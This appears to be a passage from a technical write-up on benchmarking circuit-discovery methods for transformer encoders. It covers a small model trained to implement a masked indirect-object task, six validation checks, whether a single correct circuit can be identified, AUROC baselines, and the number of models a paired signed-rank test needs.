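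The weights come from Anders and Garriga-Alonso, who gave L_IIT the largest weight because matching the program is the hardest part. Gupta and colleagues likewise found, on four tasks, that a strictness weight of half the other two usually worked best. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could minimise the three parts together only after lowering the β₂ setting of Adam, the training algorithm, from 0.999 to 0.9, which shortens its memory.

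In this example, the base is the first sentence above and the source is "MASK gave the book to Ann after Tom and Ann arrived", whose counts are 2, 1, 2. Swapping the counting head therefore makes the program leave the second name slot unmarked and answer *Mary*, although Mary occurs twice in the base. The network must learn to give the same answer.

The source should use different names, because otherwise a network that uses a different algorithm could pass. For example, the first head could average all the names at the mask, giving two parts Mary to one part John, and later components could output the rarer name. If the source changed only "to Mary" into "to John", swapping in the source's average would produce *Mary*, which is also the program's output. With Ann and Tom in the source, the average would produce *Tom*, and the network would incur a loss.

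### Checks before release

The model should pass six checks before anyone scores a method on it:

1. **Accuracy.** The right name has the highest probability in essentially every sentence with a held-back pair of names.
2. **Interchange accuracy.** The network agrees with the program after swaps of each circuit node. Anders and Garriga-Alonso average this over all nodes, but the lowest figure is more useful because an average can hide one bad node.
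3. **Outside nodes.** The seven outside nodes form 127 non-empty sets, few enough to ablate every one. None should change the answer under counterfactual, mean or zero ablation.
4. **False edges.** Patching the 49 false edges, one at a time and then all together, changes nothing. Strict IIT trains nodes, so it doesn't guarantee this.
5. **Direction.** The model fails under a causal mask.
6. **Padding.** Extra padding tokens leave the output unchanged.

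The third check needs several kinds of ablation because they can give very different results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but apparently no information about any particular city. If a planted encoder fails only under zero ablation, researchers could retrain it with zeros among the replacement values in the strictness loss.

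With a causal mask on every head, the MASK position receives information only from the words before it, which are the same in every sentence from a template. The output at that position is therefore constant within a template, and accuracy can't exceed 2% if the 50 names are equally common answers.

That result follows from the task and would hold for any circuit. A stricter check applies the causal mask to one head at a time. If only the counting head has the causal mask, the first *Mary* no longer matches the second and stays unmarked. The copying head can then copy either *Mary* or *John*, so accuracy should fall to about 50%. If only the copying head has the causal mask, accuracy should fall to about 2%. A higher figure would mean that some other component carries names to the masked position.

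### Is there only one right circuit?

A model could pass all six checks and still contain another subgraph that does the task. Identifiability is the question of whether the evidence supports only one explanation, and results so far are discouraging.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave perfect answers. They also looked for groups of neurons that matched the steps of two candidate algorithms under interchange interventions, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So 100% interchange accuracy, one of the criteria for InterpBench's main models, doesn't establish which algorithm a network uses.

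Strict IIT requires that components outside the circuit have no effect, a condition this search lacked. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar requirement as a possible remedy. They also found that networks trained on more logic gates at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, which is another reason to plant several tasks in one model.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report the same problem in GPT-2 small. They learned a mask that selects edges able to do IOI with all other edges set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, compared with about 46 for two random sets of those sizes. Both rank the correct name above the wrong one every time. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a task has many valid circuits, and they object to how Tracr and InterpBench score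 methods, because it assumes one correct circuit.

Their result is strong evidence that testing whether a subgraph can do the task by itself doesn't identify a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses both subgraphs. When they removed the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second subgraph's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second subgraph. Either way, the intact model doesn't necessarily rely on a subgraph that works by itself. The search could also choose from over 32,000 edges and only had to find a subgraph that picked the right one of two names.

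Researchers can directly test whether a planted encoder contains alternative circuits. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, and the model above has only ten nodes, which form 1,024 subsets. If the planted circuit is the only one, the 128 subsets that contain all three of its nodes should do the task and the other 896 should fail. The 54 edges have about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ subsets, too many to enumerate, but a search like that of Chen, Jin and colleagues could look for a second circuit among them. If it finds one, researchers could retrain the model, or accept both circuits and score each method against the one it matches better.

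### Scoring a method

Every method should receive the same input pairs, and patching any true edge must change the answer on at least one of them. The minimal change from "to Mary" to "to John" doesn't meet this requirement because it changes only the first name slot, which the program marks as repeated in both sentences. The copying head ignores that slot, so patching the edge from the input to the copying head has no effect. A method that measured every effect perfectly would tie this true edge with the 49 false ones and get an AUROC of 0.90. The source sentence about Ann and Tom avoids this problem because patching any of the five true edges then changes the answer.

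AUROC is a coarse measure on such a small circuit. With five true edges and 49 false ones, ranking a single true edge last lowers a perfect score to 0.80. Random rankings average 0.5, but their standard deviation is

√[ (5 + 49 + 1) / (12 · 5 · 49) ] ≈ 0.14,

so about 95% of them score between 0.23 and 0.77. A score of 0.7 on one model is therefore no evidence that a method works. Researchers should report the spread of many random rankings, and also the precision of each method's top five edges, which averages 0.09 for a random ranking.

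A second baseline would rank edges by how much the sender's output changes between the two inputs, without testing whether anything uses the change. It could do surprisingly well because, as Gupta and colleagues note, the strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant across the task's inputs. In the model above, 28 of the false edges start at nodes outside the circuit, so if those nodes are constant, the baseline ranks all 28 below the true edges. The other 26 edges, which include all five true ones, start at the input or at a circuit node. Even if the baseline ordered these 26 randomly, its AUROC would be 0.79.

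A discovery method that scores 0.8 on this model has thus identified little more than which nodes vary. The best method on MIB's planted circuit scored 0.81. MIB's model is larger, so the figures aren't comparable, but without the same baseline for that model it is hard to tell how good 0.81 is. Planting several tasks would weaken the baseline, provided the circuits for the other tasks stay active while the model does the one being tested.

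To learn whether bidirectional attention itself makes discovery harder, researchers could plant the same program in a causal twin, a decoder that is otherwise identical. The program above won't work in one, even if all the names come before the mask, because the first *Mary* can't match the second. A program that only looks left would run in both:

1. In "After Mary and John arrived, the book was given to Mary by MASK", each name checks for an earlier copy of itself.
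2. The mask position finds out which name was repeated.
3. It copies a different name.

Because researchers would train both models from scratch, they could give the decoder the mask token too. Both models would then train on the same sentences with the same objective and have the same true edges, unlike the Ettin pairs, whose objectives differ. If a method consistently did worse on the encoders in the matched pairs, the direction of attention would be the likely cause. Researchers can't use the matched pairs to measure how well a method finds circuits that use later tokens, so a benchmark also needs encoders with such circuits.

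### How many models a comparison needs

To compare two methods, researchers can score both on the same n models and apply an exact paired signed-rank test. The test ranks the models by the size of the difference in AUROC and adds up the ranks of those on which each method wins. If the methods are equally good, every difference is equally likely to favour either, so all 2ⁿ patterns of wins and losses are equally likely. The two most extreme are those in which one method always wins. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/2ⁿ:

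| Models | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |
| 11 | 0.00098 |
| 16 | 0.000031 |

InterpBench compared five methods on two encoders, which is too few to show a statistically significant difference between any two methods. Significance at the usual 0.05 level requires at least six models, and six are enough only if one method wins on all of them. If that method loses on one model, the minimum is seven models when the loss is the smallest score difference between the two methods and 12 when it is the largest. Comparing every pair of the five methods takes ten tests, so the standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.005, which requires at least nine models.

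These are minimums, and a real difference could easily go undetected. If one method is better on 80% of models, researchers using a simpler test that only counts wins need 20 models for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The models should also implement different programs. Six copies of masked IOI with different random seeds would only show which method is better on masked IOI, not on encoder circuits in general.

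InterpBench's 11 confirmed encoders would be enough for a first comparison on toy tasks, though some may need replacing. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the tasks that were public in 2024 and found that some didn't work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They list five tasks as the most robust. These include labelling tokens by frequency but not detecting trends, which are the tasks of the two encoders among the main 16 models.

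### Would the results carry over to BERT?

The main objection to this kind of benchmark is that a method may do well on planted circuits and fail on natural ones. A planted encoder has one mechanism per task and silent components around it, while natural models are messier. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that a circuit from one variant of a task was faithful on another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work in which different IOI templates led to systematically different circuits. A method that assumes one circuit per task would never score worse for that assumption on the model above.

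Good scores can't certify a method for BERT, as the objection says, but bad scores are more informative. If a method is said to find the components a model uses, and it misses them in a ten-node encoder where they are known, that claim is false in general, and the method's defenders have to explain why BERT would be easier.

Sometimes they can, as with the flattened gradients that may explain EAP's poor results on InterpBench. A failure should therefore count against a method on BERT only after someone has identified the cause and checked that it also occurs in natural encoders. Anders and Garriga-Alonso raise a related worry that if a feature-finding method doesn't find what they planted in their models, either the method or the planting could be at fault. Checks that don't depend on any discovery method, such as the six above, make it less likely that the planting is at fault.

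Anders and Garriga-Alonso also suggest narrowing the gap by planting a circuit in a model that has already learned from ordinary text. They propose fine-tuning GPT-2 small until its known IOI circuit accounts for nearly all of its performance on the task. Researchers could try the same with a small pretrained encoder and masked IOI, while still training it on ordinary masked words so that its other components stay active. The encoder would then have a known circuit for one of the many tasks it performs. The strictness loss would be hard to minimize, because hundreds of nodes that process the rest of the sentence would have to have no effect on this one answer.
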